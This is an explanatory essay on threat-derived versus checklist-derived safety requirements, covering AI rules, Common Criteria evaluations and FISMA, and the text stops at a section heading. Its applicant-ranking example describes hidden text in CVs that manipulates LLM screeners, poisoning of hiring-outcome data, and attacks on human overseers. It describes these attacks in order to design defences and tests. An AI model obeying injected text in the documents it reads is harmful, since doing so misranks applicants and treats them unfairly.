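# Threat-derived and checklist-derived safety requirements in AI regulation and standards

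## Two ways to arrive at a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a duty to take some measure against harm. Laws, technical standards and contracts impose such duties on makers of card terminals and developers of AI models alike. The measure is called a control, and it can be anything meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as encryption, a log of who did what, or a person who reviews a decision before it takes effect. A rule-maker can write a list of controls and require all of them, or it can require each organisation to work out what could go wrong with its own system and justify its controls on that basis.

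A checklist-derived requirement calls for a specific control because a rule lists it, regardless of the system's own risks. A threat-derived requirement calls for a control because of a stated threat or hazard to that particular system. A hospital may encrypt its laptops because a standard lists encryption, or because its engineers recorded that a thief could read patient records from a stolen machine. If the hospital leaves encryption out, it breaches the checklist-derived requirement even if encryption doesn't suit its systems, but it breaches the threat-derived requirement only if the threat is real and nothing else addresses it.

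Most regimes combine threat-derived and checklist-derived requirements. Cybersecurity has the longer record, with Common Criteria for products, FISMA for US federal agencies, PCI DSS for card data and Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme. AI now has guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU AI Act and the EU code of practice for the most capable models. In each, it matters who writes the threat analysis, who checks it, and what the consequences of departing from the checklist are.

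Some terms recur across all seven. A baseline is a minimum set of controls, fixed in advance for a class of systems or organisations, and an overlay is a published adjustment of a baseline for one kind of system or use. A control objective is the result a listed control should achieve, worded so that another control could also achieve it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. The assessor is the person or body that judges whether an organisation has met a requirement. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

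### Threat modelling in four questions

A threat model is a written account of what harm could occur, who or what could cause it, what it would affect, and how it could happen. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) describe it as the main engineering record of a design's security analysis. They say it can take various forms, including an operations guide or the rules of a bug bounty, which list the kinds of flaw a company will pay outside researchers to report.

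Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduces the practice to four questions. The first question in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) is "What are we working on?" Teams usually answer with a diagram of where data enters the system, what processes it and where it goes. Shostack objects to the wording people often use instead, "What are we building?", because it invites a team to analyse everything that already exists, including parts that are expensive to change. This is sensible advice for a development team, but a regulator may disagree because the old parts can carry most of the risk.

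The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack deliberately avoids the word "threat" here because he has watched engineers argue about what counts as one. Teams that want more structure can use an aid such as STRIDE, which sorts attacks into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Such aids are also checklists, but they list threats rather than controls.

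A team can answer the question "What are we going to do about it?" in ways other than adding a control. It can reduce a risk, remove its source, accept it, or pass it to someone else, such as an insurer. It can also decide not to do the thing that creates the risk. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company must then protect a store of sensitive images that it never uses again, and the analysis shows that it is better off without them.

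The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a fairly mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats and fixed them. It later grew to cover whether the work was effective and efficient. The team answers this question about its own work, but a regulator needs someone else to be able to answer it too. That requires traceability, a record linking each threat to the controls that address it, and each control to its threat and its test.

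### One system, worked both ways

A hypothetical system ranks job applicants. Applicants send CVs as PDF files, a language model scores each one against the job description, and recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores. The system adjusts its scoring every month based on who got an interview, who got the job, and who stayed six months. The EU AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, and NIST has its own recruitment use case.

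A generic list for AI systems, also invented, might run as follows:

1. Encrypt personal data in storage and in transit.
2. Log every output and keep the log for a year.
3. Have a person review each decision before it takes effect.
4. Remove names, photographs, sex and ethnicity from the model's input.
5. Filter the model's output for offensive or dangerous text.

An employer could put all five in place quickly, and an assessor who knew nothing about recruitment could confirm them.

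A requirement for the same system can also be derived from its threats. An applicant may hide text in a CV so that it is invisible on the page but still extracted by the software. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found such text in about 1 percent. They assume an attacker who controls the file and knows that employers use automated screening, but knows nothing about the particular system. More than 90 percent of the hidden passages contained no instructions to the model, only material such as lists of skills, so a check that looks only for instructions would miss most of them.

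The way an analyst words a threat affects which attacks the resulting requirement covers. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes the threat as untrusted text from the candidate reaching the channel through which the model takes its instructions, so the resulting control is to keep candidate text and instructions in separate channels. This would probably do little against a hidden list of skills, because the model treats the list as data about the candidate, as it should treat everything in a CV. A requirement that covers both injected instructions and hidden skills has to be based on the difference between what a person sees and what the machine reads.

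*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the conditions for a test. In the study, adding subtle self-promotion but no new qualifications to a CV reliably raised its ranking when candidates were of similar quality and few of them did it. When candidates varied more in quality, the effect was weaker on average, though it sometimes lifted a weaker applicant over a stronger one. A test on very unequal CVs would therefore be too easy to pass. The requirement could be that, in 500 test pools of 20 closely matched applicants, adding hidden text to one CV moves that applicant by more than one place in at most five pools (these numbers are invented).

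The monthly update opens another route of attack. Anyone who can write hiring outcomes into the records, whether a recruiter, an outside agency or the thief of a staff account, can teach the system to favour a chosen kind of applicant. Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, gives a rough idea of the scale. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that a chosen item gained exposure when as little as 0.05 percent of the data was poisoned, which would be 20 false records in a set of 40,000 hiring outcomes. The analogy is loose, and *Spattack* (2025) objects that many such attacks assume access to all or much of the interaction data, which is often unrealistic. A recruiter inside the firm may well have that access, though, so the threat stays in the threat model, with an insider as the most likely attacker. The resulting requirement, again with invented numbers, is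 that before each update the employer must add false outcomes to a copy of the data. These outcomes equal 0.5 percent of the records and all favour one agency. If that agency's applicants rise by more than two percentile points on average, the employer must strengthen its defences before the update goes live.

The system can also rank people unfairly without an attacker. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that favoured men because it had learned from a history of mostly male applicants, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) recount in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A ranker that learns from recruiters' past choices can develop the same fault. The standard test submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a detail such as the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran it on 14 language models with 24,024 paired job postings each, and found that the direction of the bias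 had reversed across model generations. If an employer corrects for a bias towards white-sounding names and then changes model, the correction could add to a bias in the other direction. The limit on bias therefore has to apply in both directions, and the test has to be repeated after every update.

The test also needs a fixed procedure. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews evidence that results shift with the wording of the prompt and the order of the candidates, including an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which order preferences and ties were comparable in size to the demographic effects under study. A requirement, with invented numbers, might be that shortlisting rates differ by less than two percentage points in either direction across 2,000 pairs, with the wording fixed beforehand and each pair shown in both orders. The number of pairs matters because chance variation is larger in small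 samples. If the system treats the two halves of a pair differently one time in ten, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the result) is about √(0.1/2,000), or 0.7 of a percentage point. With 200 pairs it would be 2.2 points, which is larger than the limit.

Set against these threats, the list looks like this:

| Listed control | Hidden text in a CV | Poisoned feedback | Unfair ranking |
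|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No effect | Little effect on insiders | No effect |
| Log of outputs | Helps an investigation afterwards | Helps only if it also covers outcome records | Supplies data for tests |
| Human review | Weak: the reviewer cannot see the text | Weak: reviewers' choices are the feedback | Partial |
| Removal of names and similar fields | No effect | No effect | Partial: related details remain |
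| Output filter | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The output filter addresses no threat, because the system produces scores and no prose, so the employer is paying for a control that protects nobody. Encryption does address a real threat, theft of the CV database, which the checklist covered and the three-threat model omitted. The threat model also omitted the possibility that the ranking is simply wrong. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many LLMs cannot consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. The paired test does not check for this, since a system that ranked candidates at random would pass it on average.

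The list is most misleading when it treats removing protected fields as the answer to unfairness. Coglianese and Crum point out that a model can still discriminate through details that correlate with race, such as zip codes, and that banning the sensitive variable can hinder developers who want to find the problem. Removal can also spoil the test. If the software strips out names, pairs that differ only in the name will pass automatically, so the pairs have to differ in postcodes or schools as well. Human review, which appears on many lists, needs its own threat model. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and academic partners, shows that attackers can also target the overseers and their tools.

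### Hazards and threats

STRIDE has no category for unfair ranking, because unfair ranking doesn't require an attacker. Safety engineers would say this gap comes from using a security method on a safety problem. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) describes safety work as protecting the world from the system, and security work as protecting the system from the world, particularly from adversaries. A hazard is a possible source of harm, with or without an attacker, and a threat is one kind of hazard. Khlaaf concludes that threat modelling on its own is poorly suited to the harms an AI system causes, and that where harm is the main concern, a safety analysis can often include the threat model.

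Safety engineers derive requirements by identifying the hazards, deciding how much risk is tolerable for each, and adding a safety function that must reach a target level of reliability. Khlaaf gives an example from automated driving. An ordinary system requirement is that the vehicle takes the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. This requirement comes from the risk of collision, and an engineer can test it.

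This dispute is partly about words. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" covers an unfair ranking as well as a forged CV, so Khlaaf's criticism applies more to catalogues of attacks and vulnerability scores than to the four questions. The criticism still matters in practice, because security specialists working from a security catalogue will tend to find attackers. Hidden text in a CV belongs to both fields because it attacks the system and harms the other applicants.

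Khlaaf also acknowledges that the safety method does not carry over fully to AI. Tolerable risk is hard to set when nobody can quantify a machine-learning model's failures. Many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software do not transfer, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. The limits in the applicant-ranking example are invented for illustration, and a real employer would have trouble defending any particular figure.

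### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules

Both methods fit into a broader classification used by scholars of regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based, or prescriptive, rule intervenes in what the firm does and specifies the equipment or steps. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to analyse its own hazards, write a plan and, in most versions, carry it out.

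Prescriptive rules work where regulated firms are alike and their technology is stable, and performance rules work where the government can measure results cheaply. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds.

A checklist is prescriptive regulation. A duty to derive one's own controls is management-based regulation, though the derived control can be a performance limit, like the two-percentage-point rule for paired CVs. But the firm sets this limit for itself, so an employer that finds two points hard to reach can choose four instead. Coglianese and Crum prefer management duties for AI in general because they think it is too varied and changeable for fixed rules. They also allow for prescriptive rules where a risk is specific and the remedy obvious, and for performance tests where a tool has a narrow, well-defined task. Ranking applicants is arguably such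 a task, in which case a regulator could set the limit for every employer.

Coglianese and Lazer's evidence from food safety shows how much hazard plans depend on being checked. From the late 1990s US meat and poultry plants had to analyse their own hazards and control the critical points, under a scheme called HACCP. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Inspectors were always on site, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two large inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review every plan. A firm also has little reason to write down a hazard that an inspector would never notice and that would be expensive to fix. Even so, Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product.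 Those before-and-after figures don't control for other causes, and the department was enforcing its own Salmonella limits at the same time, so they are weak evidence that hazard plans work, though they do suggest that outcomes can improve under a regime with bad paperwork.

### The case for each method

A checklist takes little expertise to follow, so a small employer with no security staff can use one and will pick up protections, like encryption of the CV database, that its own analysis might have missed. Checklists also make organisations easier to compare, since a missing control is the same failing everywhere. Under HACCP every violation depended on its context, which Coglianese and Lazer suggest is part of why inspectors failed to record repeat offences consistently. Checklists are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a log exists but has to argue about whether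 a procedure is "appropriate".

Derivation seems more likely to produce requirements that fit the system. It led to the outcome records and the hidden text, which the five-item list did not address, and it showed that the output filter was useless. Kohnfelder and Shostack add that anyone who assembles a product from other people's components can use the supplier's threat model to see which protections are missing and drop those that repeat what the component already does. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* recommends the method for directing effort to the most important systems instead of "random" issues from penetration tests or compliance. These arguments rest on experience and example, not measurements, and Shostack sells training in threat modelling. The HACCP reviews show that an organisation can also do its analysis badly, and that an assessor may need years to find out.

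*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. For threats that fall outside existing requirements, it recommends that standards provide a framework for risk-based decisions rather than "rigid compliance checklists that become obsolete", because new AI capabilities leave less and less time to adapt. This is the judgement of the specialists who wrote that part of the agenda, and the experts did not vote on it. Several authors disclose that they work for firms that sell security assessments or monitoring tools and could gain from the agenda's recommendations.

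The same agenda also supports some use of lists. It calls for common baselines, because without them each organisation assesses its own security, which duplicates effort and leaves gaps that attackers can use. It also calls for specific controls with measurable properties, such as encryption and network segmentation for a model's weights (its learned numbers), instead of a vague duty to protect them "adequately". It recommends realistic threat modelling, but notes that public research and disclosures show only a fraction of actual attacks, especially on the most valuable targets. If so, a company that models its threats from the published literature will miss some, and it may do better with a list from a body that has seen intelligence on those attacks.

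## Common Criteria: product security claims judged against a stated threat

A government office that buys an operating system or a firewall usually can't inspect the code, so since the 1980s governments have run schemes in which independent evaluators examine products on buyers' behalf. The United States first judged products against fixed sets of features. The Common Criteria, the international standard that took over at the end of the 1990s, was meant to start from the threats a product should resist.

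### The Orange Book's fixed classes

The US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in August 1983. A product could earn one of seven ratings, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each rating above D required certain security features and certain checks on how well the vendor had built them. At C2, for instance, users could decide who else could open their files, and the system kept an audit trail. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce labels such as "secret", whatever the file's owner wanted.

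A product could miss a class because it lacked a single feature. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of RACF, an IBM access-control product that was an early candidate for C2 but got only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this to RACF's lack of a control on object reuse, which would have ensured that a new file contained no data from deleted files. IBM's engineers had left it out because they thought it would slow the system too much. A rival product had the control and got C2.

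Evaluators could also insist on a control that addressed no threat. One vendor's system included a computer used only for administration, which no untrusted user or program could attack. A former employee of the vendor told Lipner that the evaluators still wanted an isolated security core on it, and that they "made up" interpretations when a product did not work as they expected.

The bundles had advantages. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) points out that evaluators become faster when they see many products at the same rating, and that a vendor choosing its own features might combine them badly, for example by providing strong access controls with no audit trail. But the report argues for looser bundles, because the ratings adapted slowly to new technology and gave no credit for anything outside the list. None of the ratings at that time covered network software,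 though customers would connect many of the computers to networks. LOCK, a government-funded system, had protections beyond A1 but could get no credit for them.

Trade problems probably did as much as these faults to end the Orange Book. The American programme accepted only US vendors, so other countries set up their own, and a vendor that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. Demand was also weak. Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's table for 1984 to 1998, only 15 were at B2 or higher, and commercial customers did not want the mandatory labels. The Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart, ITSEC, which had begun to grade features and assurance separately.

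### From threat to requirement

A Common Criteria evaluation is based on a security target, in which the vendor states what its product protects, against what, and how. A protection profile has the same structure but describes a type of product, such as operating systems, so that many vendors can use it.

Both documents begin with the security problem, which covers the threats, the assumptions about where and how people will use the product (such as in a locked server room), and organisational policies, which are rules the customer wants enforced whatever the threat. The author derives security objectives from these, some for the product and others for its surroundings, and then derives functional requirements from each product objective. The author normally picks these requirements from a catalogue in the standard and fills in the blanks, such as which events the product must log, but may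 write new ones where the catalogue has a gap. The method therefore uses a list too, though nobody has to implement all of it.

The last part is the rationale, whose tables must show that the objectives cover every threat, policy and assumption, that the requirements meet every objective for the product, and that each requirement supports at least one objective. They give an outside evaluator traceability that a team's own threat model may lack.

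NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency wrote for general-purpose operating systems, contains this chain:

| Step | Entry in the profile | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | P.NEED_TO_KNOW | Only authorised users who need the information may read, change or destroy it |
| Objective | O.RESIDUAL_INFORMATION | Recycling a protected resource, such as disk space, must not release what it held before |
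| Functional requirement | FDP_RIP.2 | The system purges old data from an object before anyone can reuse it |

FDP_RIP.2 is the object reuse control that RACF lacked. The NSA built the profile from Orange Book class C2 and meant it to be equivalent, so the control came before its written justification. The profile also lists no threats. The NSA derived every objective from three policies that it had drawn from a Defense Department manual. The tables are still complete, but a rationale can show only that nothing was lost between the starting point and the requirements, not that the starting point was right.

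### The Windows 2000 evaluation

Microsoft announced at the end of October 2002 that Windows 2000 had earned a Common Criteria certificate after a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment" (Microsoft, 2002). The product was rated Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) on a scale of 1 to 7, and it met an added requirement for a systematic way of fixing flaws. The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, running on a short list of Compaq and Dell machines.

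A laboratory belonging to the contractor SAIC evaluated Windows 2000. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST founded together, is the US body for Common Criteria evaluations, and its validators reviewed SAIC's work and accepted the findings. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), SAIC's team ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and devised its own tests, some of them for areas it thought Microsoft had missed or covered poorly. SAIC had also prepared the security target for Microsoft, so the same company stated the threats and judged the product against them, though the validators reviewed successive versions of the target.

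Microsoft chose the NSA profile. SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) took most of its policies and assumptions from that profile and added nine threats. Eight of them describe the system failing to do its job, for example by not restricting access, so that an unauthorised user reaches system data. A threat in that form only describes the failure of a control, so the author can always trace it to a matching requirement. It does not identify the attacker or describe what the attacker can do. None of the nine threats mentions a virus or an infected e-mail.

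The assumptions narrowed the problem further. Users would cooperate in a "benign environment", and administrators would be neither careless nor hostile. Any other system that communicated with Windows 2000 would be under the same management and security rules, which ruled out ordinary use of the internet. The NSA had said openly that its profile was for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, not from determined attacks by hostile, well-funded attackers. NIAP's validators interpreted the conditions a little more cautiously and expected that some users might try to get round the controls. Microsoft's announcement referred to "real-world scenarios" and omitted the assumption about users.

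The best-known criticism is *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, by Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. It translated the profile's conditions into advice to customers: don't connect the system to the internet, don't run e-mail, and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows 2000 met inadequate requirements. He called the NSA profile the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, although the NSA had derived a stricter profile from it that added mandatory labels. He granted that commercial Unix systems, including Linux, were no better in this respect. Shapiro also had a competing research system to promote, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7.

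His argument was weaker when he compared EAL4 to an audit in which nobody checks the numbers, and wrote that the evaluators need not examine the software at all. The official definition, which Hughes (2002) quoted in a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, requires analysis of the low-level design and a subset of the implementation, along with an independent search for vulnerabilities. His objection to the profile doesn't depend on this mistake, because more thorough checking of the same requirements would still have left out the internet.

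### Easy threats and thorough checks

A vendor that chooses its own threats can choose ones that are easy to counter. Suppose a company sells a router with a weak administration page. The company writes a security target whose only threat is eavesdropping on traffic, and it assumes that only trusted staff can reach the administration page. The router gets its certificate because the encryption works and the rationale is complete. A customer who leaves the page open to the internet is exposed through a weakness that the evaluation did not examine.

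GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report from the US Congress's audit office, explains that the Common Criteria of that period required a vendor to write a security target but not to use a protection profile. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, adds that profiles had caught on less than their designers probably expected, partly because they took independent groups a lot of time and effort to write. The vendor also picked the laboratory and paid it. Addressing each threat in the target costs money, so vendors had the same incentive to leave things out as the meat and poultry plants that Coglianese and Lazer studied. AI developers that set their own security goals have a similar incentive.

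Windows 2000 is only a partial example of the problem, because Microsoft chose the profile but the NSA wrote its generous assumptions. Vendors also did not always keep their claims to a minimum. GAO found that they tended to include elements in their security targets that government agencies might not need, which made evaluations more expensive. Even a long target can still omit the threat that matters most to a particular buyer. Products on the list of validated products had met their own claims, but the US committee that sets policy for national security systems warned that being listed did not make them secure.

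The assurance level measures how thoroughly the evaluators checked a product, so it does not correct for easy threats. Shapiro (2002) says in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that the level covers assurance and the profile covers what the product does. He gives the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could build a program that very reliably paints it red and get that program certified at EAL4. A buyer can use the level to compare two products only if evaluators judged both against the same requirements.

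Evaluators at the higher levels must try attacks that take more skill and effort, but the assumptions limit these attacks as well. Even the NSA profile, set at only EAL3, required the developer to search for obvious vulnerabilities and show that nobody could exploit them "in the intended environment". If that environment is assumed to have no hostile outsiders, the developer can dismiss a flaw that only a hostile outsider could exploit.

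### Shared profiles and exact conformance

According to Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*, US officials found the assurance levels esoteric and too subjective, and two laboratories could reach vastly different results on the same product, depending on what they chose to measure. NIAP stopped assigning levels and moved to protection profiles for specific groups of technologies.

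Each vendor used to model threats and derive requirements alone. A technical community now does this once for each type of product and specifies how laboratories should test the requirements. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) invites representatives of government agencies and industry to help write and update the profiles. A vendor copies the requirements into its security target, makes the choices that the profile leaves open, and sends the product to a laboratory, which runs the specified tests.

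NIAP requires exact conformance, which means that the security target must contain all of the profile's requirements and nothing else, except options that the profile itself offers. Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* added this rule to the standard, along with a provision for optional requirements. Under this rule, Microsoft could not have added nine threats and the extra features that went with them to the NSA profile. The rule keeps results comparable and stops vendors from filling their targets with features that laboratories have no agreed way to test.

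For the vendor, then, the requirements have become a checklist. A router maker that leaves out a mandatory control fails, even if the threat behind the control doesn't apply to its router. The checklist still comes from a threat model, and the profile lists the threats alongside the requirements, so a buyer can see why the community chose them. Industry helps write the profiles, so vendors keep some influence over the threats, but they have to persuade competitors and government customers instead of deciding alone.

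A vendor could still avoid difficult questions by choosing a profile that covers only a minor part of its product. NIAP's Policy Letter 12 addresses this. As atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* explains, the profile must cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. NIAP may also ask a vendor whose product connects to wireless networks why it has not claimed the additional module for wireless clients. (atsec is a testing laboratory that sells evaluations.)

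The older evaluations were slow and expensive. Early in the US scheme, laboratories reported that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), Cisco director Daniel Kent said evaluations usually took 10 to 18 months and should take no more than six. Products could be obsolete by the time they were approved, and agencies often found only older versions on the list. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), even Shapiro called the scheme "sound", but he said it was not cost-effective.

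Shared profiles seem to have made evaluation more routine. NIAP counted 81 product evaluations in fiscal year 2024, more than the Orange Book programme completed in its 15 years of results. The comparison overstates the newer scheme's advantage, because there are far more products to evaluate now and laboratories examine each one in less depth. The counts also don't show how much time or money a single vendor saves.

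The loss of depth was deliberate. Lipner reports that the member countries came to see no benefit in detailed examinations that required vendors to produce extensive design documents, and turned to narrowly specified features and tests. In 2014 NIAP went further and declared that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been central to the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. A laboratory that only runs the specified tests is less likely to notice a design flaw that the community did not foresee. Exact conformance also means that a product gets no credit for protections stronger than its profile requires, just as LOCK got none under the Orange Book. A new type of product cannot get a US certificate until somebody writes a profile for it.

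There is little evidence on whether evaluation makes products more secure. GAO found in 2006 that nobody had measured the effectiveness of the US scheme. Vendors, laboratories and agencies told GAO that evaluations uncovered flaws and improved how vendors developed software, and scheme officials had earlier said that about 40 percent of evaluated products gained new or extended security features as a result. But Lipner writes that once independent researchers began to publish vulnerabilities in commercial products in the late 1990s, it became clear that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He cites a 2008 presentation at the Common Criteria's own conference. All this evidence concerns the older, more thorough evaluations. It gives a good reason to abandon them, but it doesn't show that narrower tests against a shared threat model work better.

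### The scheme in 2025 and 2026

The Common Criteria is moving from version 3.1 to its current edition, Common Criteria (2022). Under the timetable in atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), most new evaluations under version 3.1 had to start by the end of June 2024, but those with exact conformance can start until 31 December 2026. After that, new evaluations must follow the 2022 edition, though they can still use profiles written for version 3.1 until the end of 2027. The extra time matters most to schemes like the American one, where every evaluation depends on a profile and NIAP has 52 to maintain.

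The European Union has kept graded assurance. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which the European Commission adopted by regulation in January 2024, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces the member states' national schemes. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and a product's level depends on how demanding the evaluators' vulnerability analysis is, including how capable an attacker they imitate. Vendors can write their own security targets with or without a protection profile, so a buyer comparing two products at the "high" level still needs to read which threats and assumptions each vendor chose.

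## FISMA: a control catalogue for US federal agencies

An agency can buy a certified firewall and still configure it badly or connect it to a poorly maintained network. Product evaluation doesn't cover those problems, so Congress made agencies responsible for the security of the systems they run. It did this through the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002, most of which it replaced in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, also called FISMA.

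The 2002 act leans towards deriving security requirements from an agency's own risks. According to GAO's *Agencies Need to Implement Consistent Processes in Authorizing Systems for Operation* (2004), it requires agencies to assess the risk and magnitude of harm periodically, adopt policies that reduce risk cost-effectively to an acceptable level, and test their controls at least once a year. But the act also made NIST's minimum standards compulsory, and these direct agencies to Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls. An agency therefore has to consider its own risks, but it starts from NIST's catalogue.

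### From an impact rating to an authorisation

The agency first rates how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (someone alters the data) and of availability (the system stops working). Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The system as a whole takes the highest of the three ratings. If a federal agency ran the hypothetical applicant-ranking system, it might rate confidentiality and integrity moderate, but availability low because recruiters could read CVs themselves for a week. The system would then be rated moderate overall.

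That rating determines the baseline. In the current edition, NIST's low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370. These counts include "enhancements" that make a basic control stricter.

The agency then tailors the baseline. It can drop controls that don't apply, such as rules for wireless access where there is no wireless network, replace a control it can't use with another that gives similar protection, and add controls from the rest of the catalogue. Many controls contain blanks that somebody has to fill in, such as how many failed logins lock an account. Rich Kellet, a security officer at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, learned this from a contract. In Jackson's *The FISMA paradigm*, Kellet warns that an agency can't just tell a vendor to "follow 800-53", and recommends a list of specific deliverables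 with a standard for each.

Once the controls are in place, an assessor tests them and reports the weaknesses. A senior agency official reads the results, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, signs an authorisation to operate. In the early years agencies called these steps certification and accreditation, and had to repeat them at least every three years. NIST now puts more weight on continuous monitoring. Each agency's inspector general, a legally independent internal watchdog, evaluates the whole security programme every year.

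### Where threats come in

The baseline depends only on impact, so two systems whose failure would do equal harm get the same controls, even if foreign spies want the data in only one of them. A practical argument for this is that officials can agree more easily on how bad a leak would be than on how likely it is, and most agencies can't see the intelligence that would show who is after their data. The baselines also reflect some view of the threat, because NIST's staff know a good deal about attacks. But unlike a Common Criteria rationale, the baselines don't link each control to a threat, so an agency that wants to drop a control has to work out for itself what the control was for.

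NIST warned in the 2013 edition of the catalogue that its baselines did not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay in a network for months. An agency facing these threats had to identify them in its risk assessment and tailor its baseline by adding controls. One of the agency's own officials decided whether it had added enough.

This makes the risk assessment decisive for applicant ranking. The moderate baseline includes a control that requires input validation, which an agency could satisfy by confirming that each CV is a readable PDF. The check would catch hidden text in a CV only if someone had thought to look for it. NIST is now writing AI overlays for the same catalogue to identify some of these threats.

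Central government can also set requirements for agencies in response to specific threats. The 2014 act lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding directives in response to a known or suspected threat, vulnerability or risk, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does this work. Agencies receive each directive as a checklist, but CISA has derived it from a specific security concern. The directives are only weakly binding, however. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that over 75 percent of civilian agencies missed a deadline for securing cloud services, and that according to the department's inspector general CISA has no power to compel them. An agency that departs from the rules risks a bad report and questions in Congress, but not a fine.

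### Grades for paperwork

A House committee gave the government as a whole a D for 2003, a D+ for 2004 and 2005, and a C- for 2006. According to the House Committee on Government Reform's hearing record *No Computer System Left Behind* (2006), the committee worked from reports by agencies' chief information officers and inspectors general on matters such as staff training, system inventories and tests of contingency plans.

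An agency's grade could change quickly. *Uncle Sam Gets a C-Minus for Information Security* (2007) reports that the housing department rose from D+ to A+ in one year, partly because it had completed its first full inventory. An inventory is useful, since an agency can't protect machines it doesn't know it has, but the department's defences probably didn't improve as much as its grade. In the same article, Forrester analyst Khalid Kark rejected the idea that a D or an F means an agency can be hacked.

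Bruce Brody, a former security chief at the Department of Energy, said in Government Executive's *FISMA Fizzles*, "You can cook the grades." An agency could raise its score by paying contractors to write up its systems one by one, often with recycled text, while an agency that fixed its network as a whole scored badly while doing so. The Transportation Department's former chief information officer said this had happened there. Scott Charbo, then chief information officer at Homeland Security, disagreed and said that a fully compliant agency was a secure one, even though his own department was getting failing grades at the time.

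In 2004, GAO examined 32 critical systems at four agencies, which it chose mainly because they reported high rates of accreditation. Only 23 of the systems had a current risk assessment, and only 22 had test results. The documents identified the residual risk for just 17, so for the other 15 they did not show what risk the authorising official was accepting. Yet all 24 large agencies had told GAO that their procedures required a current risk assessment, and 23 had said that theirs required residual risk to be identified.

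This damages the threat-derived part of the process most. An agency with an outdated risk assessment still has its baseline, but it has lost the step meant to adapt that baseline to its adversaries. Counting assessments doesn't reveal the problem. In testimony three months earlier, GAO had reported that the share of systems assessed for risk rose from 65 to 78 percent in fiscal year 2003, according to the agencies' own figures. Two years later, eight inspectors general still called their agency's accreditation process "poor".

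### Inspectors general and the meaning of "effective"

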